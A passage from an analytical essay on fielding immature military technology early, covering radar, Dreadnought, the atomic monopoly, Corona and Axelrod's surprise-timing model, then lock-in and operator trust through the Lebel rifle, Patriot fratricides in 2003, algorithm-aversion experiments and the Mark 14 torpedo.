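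Chain Home was therefore immature when the government ordered it but fairly mature by the time the RAF used it in battle. Its stations began a continuous watch in spring 1939 (Lynch puts this a year earlier), about two years after the RAF took over the first one. The Luftwaffe found no good way to counter it by day, and in September 1940 turned increasingly to night bombing, against which Chain Home was much less help. By these dates, Britain's lead lasted roughly 18 months and covered the decisive battle.

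Lynch concedes that the Luftwaffe might have failed even without Chain Home, though he expects Britain would have lost more fighters on the ground. If Britain had spent one more year on development and started its continuous watch in spring 1940, the watch would still have begun before the battle, but with only a few months for operators to practise and for faults like Canewdon's to appear. Britain gained from starting early mainly because it used the extra time for testing.

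### HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy laid down Dreadnought in October 1905 and had it at sea for trials a year later, at a time when battleships usually took about three years to build. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, managed this partly by taking gun turrets meant for two older-style battleships, which then didn't enter service until 1908. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than earlier battleships.

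Experts disagree about how new Dreadnought's technology was. Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, describes the ship as a new arrangement of existing technologies. He adds that Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship first but built more slowly. Andrea and Mauro Gilli reply in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that many of the components had only just been invented or were still in development. Farley seems right about the engines, since the navy had already tried turbines in destroyers and a cruiser, but the Gillis are more convincing on gunnery. Ten big guns are most useful at long range, and the navy did not choose between two rival systems for aiming them until 1913. Dreadnought's designers also put the mast from which officers observed the fall of shot behind a funnel, where smoke could blind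 them.

Germany's first equivalent to HMS Dreadnought, SMS Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted a little under three years. Britain went to war with Germany almost five years later. Dreadnought never fought another battleship, and the only enemy vessel it sank was a submarine that it rammed.

Fisher may not have been able to avoid devaluing dozens of Britain's older battleships, because American and Japanese ships with more big guns were already on the way and would have made the old fleet much less valuable by about 1910 anyway. But he could have let another country go first, as Britain did in 1859 when France launched La Gloire, the first ocean-going ironclad warship. British yards replied within two years with HMS Warrior, which was larger and faster. Britain had the fastest shipyards in the world, so Fisher could probably have repeated this.

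Those shipyards also gave Britain its lasting advantage. It ordered eight of the new ships in the 1909 programme alone, and when war began in 1914 it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for its larger ships, and finished only that summer. Going first may have helped Britain a little by giving its builders practice, but money and industrial capacity explain much more of the margin.

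### The atomic monopoly

The United States used one of its two types of atomic bomb without testing it first. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so simple that its makers were confident it would work. They also had only enough uranium for one bomb. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later was more complicated, and they had tested its design once, in New Mexico in July.

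Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still dispute how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan on 8 August. If the bombs shortened the war even by weeks, waiting for further tests would have led to heavy loss of life. Japan could neither match nor counter the bombs, and *p* was already one.

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The two countries did not fight each other in that time, so its value has to be judged by diplomacy, where American officials expected a good deal from it. At the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether his American counterpart, James Byrnes, had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov made no important concessions, and the meeting ended without agreement.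 In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin.

The return was poor partly because the atomic bomb was still rough and scarce. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days. During the Berlin crisis President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. It took several years after 1945 for American units to be able to reliably use the capability that rivals had seen that year.

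The monopoly probably had some benefits that are harder to measure. It helped the United States shrink its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years while the Soviet army remained large. It may also have encouraged western European governments to join an alliance against a stronger neighbour. Soviet forces did not attack the aircraft supplying Berlin, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may explain some of this restraint, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, having just come through a ruinous one.

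The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Ten months later, with the monopoly over, North Korea invaded the South with Soviet approval, starting the first major war of the nuclear age.

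### The Corona satellite

President Eisenhower approved Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite, in February 1958. The satellite took pictures and dropped the film in a capsule, which an aircraft was supposed to catch as it parachuted down over the Pacific. Almost none of this had been done before. To hide the satellite's purpose, the government announced the launches as a scientific programme called Discoverer.

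None of the first 12 numbered flights, from February 1959 to June 1960, ended with a recovered capsule. Some rockets failed to reach orbit. The film tore in the vacuum of space until engineers replaced its acetate base with polyester. One capsule fired its rocket in the wrong direction and went into a higher orbit. The thirteenth flight carried instruments instead of a camera, and its capsule came back safely on 11 August 1960. The fourteenth carried a camera, and an aircraft caught its film on 19 August.

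That film covered about 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 spy plane flights of the previous four years combined. The pictures were far less sharp, showing nothing smaller than about 35 feet across, while U-2 photographs showed objects of two or three feet. But U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had stopped in May, when a Soviet missile shot one down, and there was no other practical way to get pictures.

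The Corona spy satellites remained unreliable for years, but they still settled an important argument about Soviet missile strength. In June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, largely because of Corona, it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The revision came during a crisis over Berlin, when overestimating Soviet strength could have done real harm.

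The first successful Soviet photographic satellite flew in April 1962, about 20 months after Corona's first film. No war broke out in that time. Losing the lead mattered much less than it did for Dreadnought, because the Soviet satellite did not make American photographs less useful. Corona kept working until 1972, by which time its cameras could show objects about six feet across.

### What the successes had in common

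Four remembered successes cannot show how often fielding rough technology early pays off, but they suggest some conditions that made success more likely. For each condition, there are also cases that lacked it.

Knowing when a technology will be needed helps a great deal. After the Munich crisis of September 1938, British officials set a deadline of 1 April 1939 for completing the radar chain. Corona's engineers knew that the U-2 could not keep flying over the Soviet Union for much longer, and the atomic bomb was ready during a war. Fisher had no such date, and Britain used up Dreadnought's lead in peacetime. A government that knows the date can also judge how long to keep testing. But an urgent need is not enough, as Germany found with the Me 262.

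Practice by the surrounding organisation probably mattered more than the quality of the equipment. At 7.02 on the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates operating a radar in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had gone to breakfast. The officer on duty, Kermit Tyler, had been there only once before. He assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and told the privates not to worry. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor followed. DeGering calls this a failure of organisation more than of technology. A lack of spare parts also played a part by limiting most of the island's radars to three hours a day, but this radar had detected the aircraft. JSTARS is a partial exception because its operators were hastily trained, though they reported to a large and experienced force.

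It also helps if failures do little damage and are easy to see. A failed Corona flight lost a rocket and a satellite but endangered no troops, and engineers could usually learn from it what to fix before the next one. Germany did not discover the faults in its Type XXI submarine until dozens of boats were already under construction. Early fielding can still succeed when a failure would do serious damage, as with the Hiroshima bomb, which might have given Japan the whole American supply of bomb-grade uranium if it had not exploded.

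A lead is more valuable when the rival is slow to respond. In May 1939 the Luftwaffe sent an airship along the English coast to listen for signals from the new radar towers, but its crew heard only static. A German plan for air war against Britain that year did not mention British radar, according to WW2Today's *'Enemy Sighted'*. In August 1940 Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, doubted there was any point in continuing to attack the radar sites. Germany responded to Dreadnought much more purposefully, and Britain lost that lead before it could use it in war.

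A government can find out beforehand whether its crews have practised and roughly how bad a failure would be, but how quickly a rival will respond is much harder to predict. Britain could not have counted on Göring's mistake, and the CIA's best estimate for the Soviet bomb was wrong by almost four years.

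## Does using a new weapon early hand the enemy its countermeasure?

A rival often responds faster once it has seen a weapon in action. After British tanks attacked on the Somme in 1916, the Germans issued bullets that could pierce their armour. The side with a new weapon has to decide whether to use it now and let the enemy start on a countermeasure, or save it for a more important battle. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this decision mathematically.

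### When to spend a surprise

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, listed double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as means of surprise that their owner may lose by using them. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to computer attacks that exploit flaws the target has not yet found. The owner knows what is at stake now but only the odds of what will be at stake later. The model has six quantities (*P* stood for peacetime costs in an earlier formula, but means persistence here):

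- *s*, the stakes, is what the owner would gain by using the weapon now.
- *T*, the threshold, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it.
- *G*(*T*) is the average gain when the stakes reach *T*.
- *w*, the discount factor, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- *P*, persistence, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the owner does not use it now.
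- *S*, stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.

Let *V* be the weapon's total value to its owner. Using it brings in *G*(*T*) + *wSV* on average, which is today's gain plus the value of a weapon that may survive. Waiting brings in *wPV*. Weighting the two by how often the stakes reach the threshold, and solving for *V*, gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

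The best threshold is the one with the highest *V*. At that threshold, the owner should use the weapon whenever

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*) × *V*

The right-hand side is the loss from using the weapon, and it depends on the gap between *P* and *S*. The loss is small if the enemy will soon discover the weapon anyway, or cannot counter it even after seeing it.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6. They set *w* at 0.9 and *S* at half of *P*. If *P* is 0.1, the weapon will probably be useless within a year, and the best policy is to use it at once, whatever the roll. This policy is worth 3.66, compared with 1.09 for waiting for a 6. If *P* is 0.8, the best policy is to wait for a 3 or more. The chance of such a roll is two in three and the average gain is 4.5, so *V* is 3 divided by 0.52, or 5.77.

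International politics is less even than a die, because a major war matters far more than an ordinary crisis. To represent this, the six faces can pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With *P* at 0.8 and *S* at 0.4, the best threshold then rises from the third face to the fourth, which is worth about 20.3:

| Lowest face on which the owner acts | Value with payoffs of 1 to 6 | Value with payoffs of 1 to 32 |
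|---|---|---|
| First | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| Second | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| Third | 5.77 | 19.2 |
| Fourth | 5.43 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| Sixth | 2.94 | 15.7 |

Even with the uneven payoffs, saving the weapon for the largest event is slightly worse than using it every year, because the weapon often expires before that event comes. Thresholds near the best one work nearly as well, so a government does not need very precise estimates.

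The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, fits the model well. It relied on four flaws, and a software company might have found and fixed any of them, so *P* was low. It also hid its effects and escaped detection for 17 months, so *S* was fairly high. The low *P* and fairly high *S* were both reasons to use it early.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the model defines the stakes too vaguely, and that in a polarised political climate every situation looks high-stakes. They also point out that next year's stakes depend on this year's, whereas rolls of a die are independent, and that the model leaves out the losses that can follow when the enemy discovers the weapon. In a simple version of their own model, where gains and losses are constant or fade steadily, the owner should use the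 weapon immediately or never, and waiting makes sense only if the stakes may rise.

*S* is also hard to estimate. In September 2010, while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, metals that electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports at the time. Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China wasted a powerful weapon on a small dispute, because importers began investing in other sources. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some foreign car plants soon had to stop production. Importers had done much less to protect themselves than Axelrod and Iliev expected.

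### Gas, mines, foil and fuzes

On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 160 tons of chlorine from almost 6,000 cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* reports that the gas killed over 1,000 French colonial troops and that the rest fled. The Germans were not ready to exploit the gap this left. The historian Robson explains that Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, wanted to test the gas and cover the transfer of eleven divisions to the Russian front. Canadian and British troops closed the gap, according to the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015). Within about three weeks Allied soldiers had basic protection, and in September the British released chlorine themselves at Loos.

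In the model's terms, Germany used a weapon with low *S* on a low roll. But *P* was also low by the day of the attack. The cylinders had been in the front trenches while the Germans waited for the right wind, and the British had known about the preparations for several days, although they expected the attack to fail. Once the cylinders were in place, Germany had good reason to use them quickly. Its mistake was installing them without reserves to follow up the attack.

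Germany made a similar mistake with the magnetic mine in the autumn of 1939. The mine lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel ship passing overhead changed the magnetic field. British minesweepers were equipped only to cut the cables of moored mines, so they could not clear it. The mines sank many ships and threatened to close the port of London, but Germany had only a small stock. On the night of 22 November a German aircraft dropped one on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary, where low tide exposed it. John Ouvry, a naval officer, took it apart the next day.

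Britain had laid its own magnetic mines in 1918, so its scientists mainly needed the details of the German design. Ships soon carried electric coils that reduced their magnetic field, and by the spring of 1940 minesweepers could set off the mines safely with electric cables. *C*, the time until the enemy could counter the weapon, was about half a year. Germany might have kept the secret longer by using only submarines, which laid the mines in deeper water.

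Both Britain and Germany held back radar-jamming foil. By 1942 British scientists knew that strips of metal foil, cut to about half a radar's wavelength, would fill its screen with false echoes. For more than a year, British commanders kept bombers from dropping the strips because they feared that the Luftwaffe would copy them and use them in raids on British cities. The Germans had also invented the strips and were keeping them secret for the same reason.

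The RAF first used radar-jamming foil over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent in earlier raids on the city. The Germans soon relied more on fighters that found the bombers by eye, and by early 1944 many of their night fighters had a new radar that the foil did not affect. On the night of 30 March 1944 the RAF lost 95 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg. The foil had given it a strong advantage for perhaps half a year.

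The British delayed using foil to protect a secret that the Germans already knew. The delay was still reasonable in 1942, when the Luftwaffe might have used foil in heavy raids on Britain. Paulson and Griffin want the model to include this kind of loss. The delay was harder to defend by the spring of 1943, when most German bombers were deployed in Russia and the Mediterranean. The RAF lost more than 800 bombers between March and July 1943, and foil would have saved some of them.

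The Allies used the proximity fuze early but limited the risk of the enemy copying it. American warships used it against Japanese aircraft from January 1943, but for nearly two years Allied commanders banned it wherever the enemy might recover an unexploded shell, mainly because they feared that German gunners would use a copy against Allied bombers. In the summer of 1944, British guns used it against V-1s near the coast. Commanders had already agreed to release it for land battles when the Germans attacked in the Ardennes that December, and American artillery used it to burst shells above German infantry. German troops captured some of the fuzes, but the war ended before Germany could copy or counter them.

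The model treats *S* as a fixed property of the weapon, but the Allies could change the fuze's *S* by choosing where to fire it. Over the open sea, *S* was almost as high as *P*, so the navy could use the fuze every day at little risk. The German airmen at Shoeburyness lowered their mine's *S* by dropping it where they did.

These cases are only a loose check on the model, because nobody estimated *P* or *S* at the time, and values picked afterwards can easily justify almost any decision.

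### Showing a weapon to deter

In peacetime, a state may want its rival to know about a weapon, because a secret weapon deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses capabilities that, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was secretly tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans took years to recover even part of that ability.

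Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, suggest asking whether the state has another way to do the same job and how easily the enemy could respond. They argue that states tend to follow this logic, and are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the enemy may be unable to counter. In 1983 the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio, to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a programme called Canopy Wing for interfering with Soviet command systems. It apparently gave no hint of this programme, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily.

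Both conditions fit Axelrod's model. A state loses less by exposing a capability it can replace, and *S* is high if the enemy is slow to respond. But an enemy that cannot counter a weapon may still copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate the danger of technology spreading in *Correspondence*, and the British had the same worry about foil. This danger matters most when the enemy would gain more from the technology than its inventor would.

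Stealth aircraft show how a state can reveal part of a secret. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that the American press was writing about stealth research by 1975, and that Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed the work in 1980. But the government hid the F-117 until 1988. The Air Force nearly used it in a 1986 raid on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it. In the model's terms, Weinberger turned down a low roll, and a higher one came five years later in the war with Iraq.

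The Soviet Union responded to stealth by raising its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year. Even so, American intelligence judged in 1985 that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach of showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. However, combat eventually exposes some of those details. In 1999 Serbian gunners shot down an F-117, and Serbia reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. Mahnken attributes the loss partly to luck and to overconfident American planning.

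Secrecy also has drawbacks. It added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price of the B-2 stealth bomber. In the 1860s France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made hardly any difference in the war against Prussia in 1870. The F-117's pilots avoided this problem by practising for years in Nevada.

Experts disagree about whether a crisis is a good time to reveal a weapon. Mahnken thinks that revealing one during a crisis is unlikely to change the other side's mind, and prefers to do it in peacetime. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for it in a crisis, for example as a substitute for military action. AI may be especially hard to reveal convincingly, because a rival can photograph a new missile but has little reason to believe a claim about software.

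### How the model applies to AI

Axelrod's model allows only use or non-use, but a state can also field a weapon or exercise with it without sending it into combat. Mahnken observes that a rival has more chances to learn about a system once the owner tests and deploys it, more still once the owner uses it in combat or exports it, and the most if the rival captures one.

If a military fields a drone that uses AI to recognise tanks, for example, the enemy may learn that the drone exists and roughly how many there are. In an exercise, the enemy's satellites and listening ships might record its movements and radio signals. In combat, the enemy also sees how it reacts to decoys and jamming, and may recover a wreck. If the wreck contains a readable copy of the AI model, enemy engineers can test thousands of disguises against it in a laboratory. Encrypting the model or running it on a distant server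 would make that harder, but a drone that relies on a server would need a radio link that the enemy could jam.

The recognition software might have high *P* and low *S*, because it could work for years if the enemy never studied it but fail soon after the enemy learned what fooled it. That favours saving it for a major war. Using it against a weaker opponent is risky even if that opponent cannot exploit what it learns, because the opponent could pass the wreckage to someone who can, as Serbia reportedly did.

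By contrast, a military gains almost nothing by saving a commercial language model that helps staff sort intelligence reports. If rivals will soon have something as good, *P* is low whatever the owner does, and *S* is close to *P* because the enemy sees little of how staff use the model. *P* may also be falling for stored cyber weapons. Axelrod and Iliev argue that it falls as more people search for software flaws, and AI that finds flaws quickly should lower it further.

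Even the prospect of a major war may not justify saving a capability that expires quickly. Suppose that using it is worth 1 in an ordinary year and 100 in a major war, and that the chance of such a war is 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the annual discount factor, *w*, is 0.9, and that the capability's chance of lasting another year if used, *S*, is half its chance if unused, *P*. If *P* is 0.8, saving the capability for the war is worth nearly twice as much as using it every year. If *P* is 0.3, using it every year is slightly better.

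Software also offers a way to raise *S* that a mine or a shell does not. If engineers can retrain the tank-recognition model within days of the enemy finding a disguise, the force loses much less by using it. But the force will know less about the faults of each retrained version because it is new.

A low *P* supports early use more than it supports skipping tests, because the model assumes that the weapon works. Suppose three months of trials would raise the chance that it works to 90 per cent, and that the owner will use it only once, for the same gain now or later. If *P* is 0.8, the delay reduces the weapon's value by about 8 per cent, so the trials are worthwhile unless the untested version is already more than 83 per cent likely to work. If *P* is 0.1, the delay reduces the value by about 45 per cent, and the threshold falls to 49 per cent. These figures assume that a failure does no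 harm. If a failure might kill the owner's own troops, trials make sense even when the untested weapon's chance of working is above these thresholds.

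## Do early failures lock in poor designs and lose operators' trust?

The harm from a weapon's early failure can go beyond one lost opportunity. Lock-in can keep an inferior design in service for decades because money, training and supply already depend on it. Distrust has the opposite effect. People who have seen a weapon fail may refuse to use it even after engineers have repaired it, which can keep a good design out of service.

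### The Lebel rifle

In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille invented a smokeless powder about three times as powerful as black powder. Soldiers using it could shoot farther, and no cloud of smoke gave away their position. The French army spent 1885 comparing calibres and testing an American repeating rifle. It planned to test an Austrian one and design a new cartridge the next year. In January 1886 a new war minister, Georges Boulanger, cancelled these plans and gave a team one year to produce a rifle.

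The team met the deadline by adapting what France already had. It took an existing rifle's magazine, a tube under the barrel that held eight cartridges, which the soldier had to push in one at a time. To reuse the tools for the old 11-millimetre cartridge, it narrowed the neck of the case to 8 millimetres, which left the cartridge with a fat base and a steep taper.

France's Lebel rifle entered service in 1887. In German tests that winter it fired 43 rounds a minute, compared with 26 for Germany's Mauser, and this was one reason Chancellor Bismarck resisted pressure for war with France. But in 1888 Germany adopted a smokeless rifle with a box magazine that a soldier could load with a five-cartridge clip. France's lead lasted perhaps two years, allowing for the time Germany needed to issue the new rifles.

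France kept the Lebel for much longer. When it introduced a pointed bullet in 1898, engineers had to cut a groove in the base of each cartridge, because in a tube magazine the tip of one bullet rests against the next cartridge and might set it off. France adopted a semi-automatic replacement in 1912 but suspended production because war seemed close. The Lebel was still the basic French infantry rifle in 1914, and French factories eventually made about 3.45 million of them.

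Large stocks of a weapon do not always lock a country into using it. A mediocre design may last longer than a bad one because the need to replace it is less obvious. Germany had just bought 780,000 black-powder Mausers when the Lebel appeared, but it started replacing them almost at once because they were clearly outclassed. The Lebel was only somewhat worse than its later rivals, so replacing it never seemed urgent until it was too late.

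Another year of trials might have given France a better magazine and cartridge. Germany designed its 1888 rifle in response to the Lebel, so a French delay would probably have delayed that rifle too. The risk was that another country would field a smokeless-powder rifle first, since Alfred Nobel patented his own smokeless powder in 1887.

### Britain's return to muzzle-loaders

Britain gave up on an early design much faster. In 1854, when most artillery still loaded at the muzzle, William Armstrong proposed a rifled gun that loaded at the breech, or rear end. Gunners closed the breech with a heavy metal block and tightened a screw behind it. The design worked fairly well in small field guns, so Britain scaled it up and built 959 seven-inch guns between 1859 and 1864.

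The screw on Britain's Armstrong breech-loading gun could not reliably hold the breech block against the pressure of a large charge. When British ships bombarded Kagoshima in Japan in 1863, their Armstrong guns had 28 accidents in 365 rounds. Britain stopped making the guns the next year, and an official committee judged muzzle-loaders simpler and cheaper.

The committee had a good case at the time, because muzzle-loaders were safer and could take heavier charges. But Britain kept building them for about 15 years, while the German firm Krupp improved its breech-loaders. In the 1870s slower-burning powders began to favour longer barrels, which were awkward to load from the muzzle on a ship. In January 1879 a gun crew on HMS Thunderer loaded a muzzle-loader twice without noticing. The gun burst and killed 11 men. Britain returned to breech-loading soon afterwards.

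The fault in the Armstrong gun lay in one kind of breech, but it seems to have turned many officers against breech-loading in general. By the 1870s this distrust had also led to lock-in, because Britain's ships, factories and gunners were suited to muzzle-loaders. It is unclear how much the distrust and the lock-in each delayed the return to breech-loaders.

### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot air-defence missile was trusted too much at first and then too little. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on it in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft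 to hit. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

The Army turned to Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step. It came out of the war very confident in that mode, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in 1992, without success. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he adds that operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training did not cover it. Patriot was thus still immature for its crews after 19 years in service, although testers knew about its faults.

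On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in what they thought was self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found many contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
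- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture.
- The operators had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

The American investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The finding about the crew is hard to fault, but the procedures were a large part of the problem.

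After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status. He meant only to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the first available launcher would then fire by itself. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

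The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped them all. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about one in every 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days, but it was two of Patriot's 11 engagements. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

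The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, reacted more strongly. After the second shootdown it barred them from firing without specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles for it to stop. The restriction made sense in a war that was nearly won, with so many friendly aircraft overhead. Similar limits were still in place in 2017, and they would matter more against an enemy with many missiles. By then the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications, but had not lengthened their training much.

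### Experiments on trust

Patriot's commanders had good reason for distrust, but people also abandon algorithms that perform better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. One group first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the correct answers, another made 15 predictions of its own, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

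People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate than theirs. In the bonus round, the model's predictions missed by 22 percentile points on average, while people's own missed by almost 27. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. People's confidence in their own predictions hardly changed after they saw their own mistakes. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen that the model's were more accurate.

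Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because a model that misses by 22 points is not very good. But the effect also appeared in two experiments where the model's errors were only about half as large as people's, although in one of them the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model do better. Most participants were students or online workers with a few dollars at stake, so the results suggest a tendency but give little indication of how strong it would be in a military crew.

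A small amount of control can overcome much of this aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) describes an experiment in which only 32 per cent of participants chose a model whose forecasts they could not change. When participants could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, 76 per cent chose the model, and they moved its forecasts by less than five points on average. This supports the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control, but a Patriot crew with a minute to decide has little time to make adjustments.

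Newer experiments with military participants have found more distrust than many people expected. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. They tended to discount its recommendations, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, but were less averse when the recommendations came with an explanation. Defense One (2026) reports a study that compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, partly to test whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers accept faulty advice more readily. The results did not support the fear that such tools will necessarily cause more accidents, but the cadets were answering questions about an imaginary mission, without the fatigue of a long shift.

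Operators can also trust a system too much. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, flight crews with automated aids followed incorrect cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked to each other less before acting, so a second crew member may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In an experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A force that fields AI quickly after a short course may therefore end up with many users who rely on it too much.

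These results are consistent if trust depends on what people have seen. The participants who rejected the statistical model had just watched it make mistakes. Patriot crews had heard for years that their system worked, and long quiet shifts gave them little reason to doubt it. Operators could either reject untested AI or trust it, depending on whether its early errors are easy to notice.

### How the Mark 14 torpedo recovered

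The US Navy began designing the Mark 14 torpedo in 1931. The torpedo had a secret exploder that was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off under the hull, where it would do the most damage. Torpedoes were expensive and the navy was short of money, so it did almost no live testing. In its only live trial of the magnetic exploder, in 1926, the navy had fired two shots at an old submarine, and one failed to explode.

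The Mark 14 torpedo had three faults, and each made the next harder to detect. It ran about ten feet too deep, so it often passed under its target. Captains complained, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia and measured the depth of the holes.

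Once the navy had corrected the depth, it became clear that the magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. Some captains secretly disabled it, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the submarines under his command to do the same. That left the ordinary contact exploder, whose firing pin tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Lockwood's staff tested the pin by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropping others from a crane. About seven in ten failed when they struck at a right angle. Submarines began sailing with a better pin in September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

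If seven in ten square hits were duds, firing three live torpedoes at a cliff in peacetime would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one dud. The navy saved the price of a few torpedoes by skipping this test, and as a result went nearly two years without reliable service from its main submarine weapon.

Crews came to trust the repaired Mark 14 torpedo, which stayed in service until 1980. American submarines sank more than half of the Japanese merchant tonnage lost in the war, most of it after the repairs, although they also used a newer electric torpedo. Each of the Mark 14's faults had a physical cause that sailors could see for themselves, which helped them trust the repairs. An AI model's errors seldom come from one broken part, and retraining it to remove one error can introduce another, so it may be harder to convince people who have lost confidence in a model that it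 has been fixed.

### Would modular software prevent lock-in?

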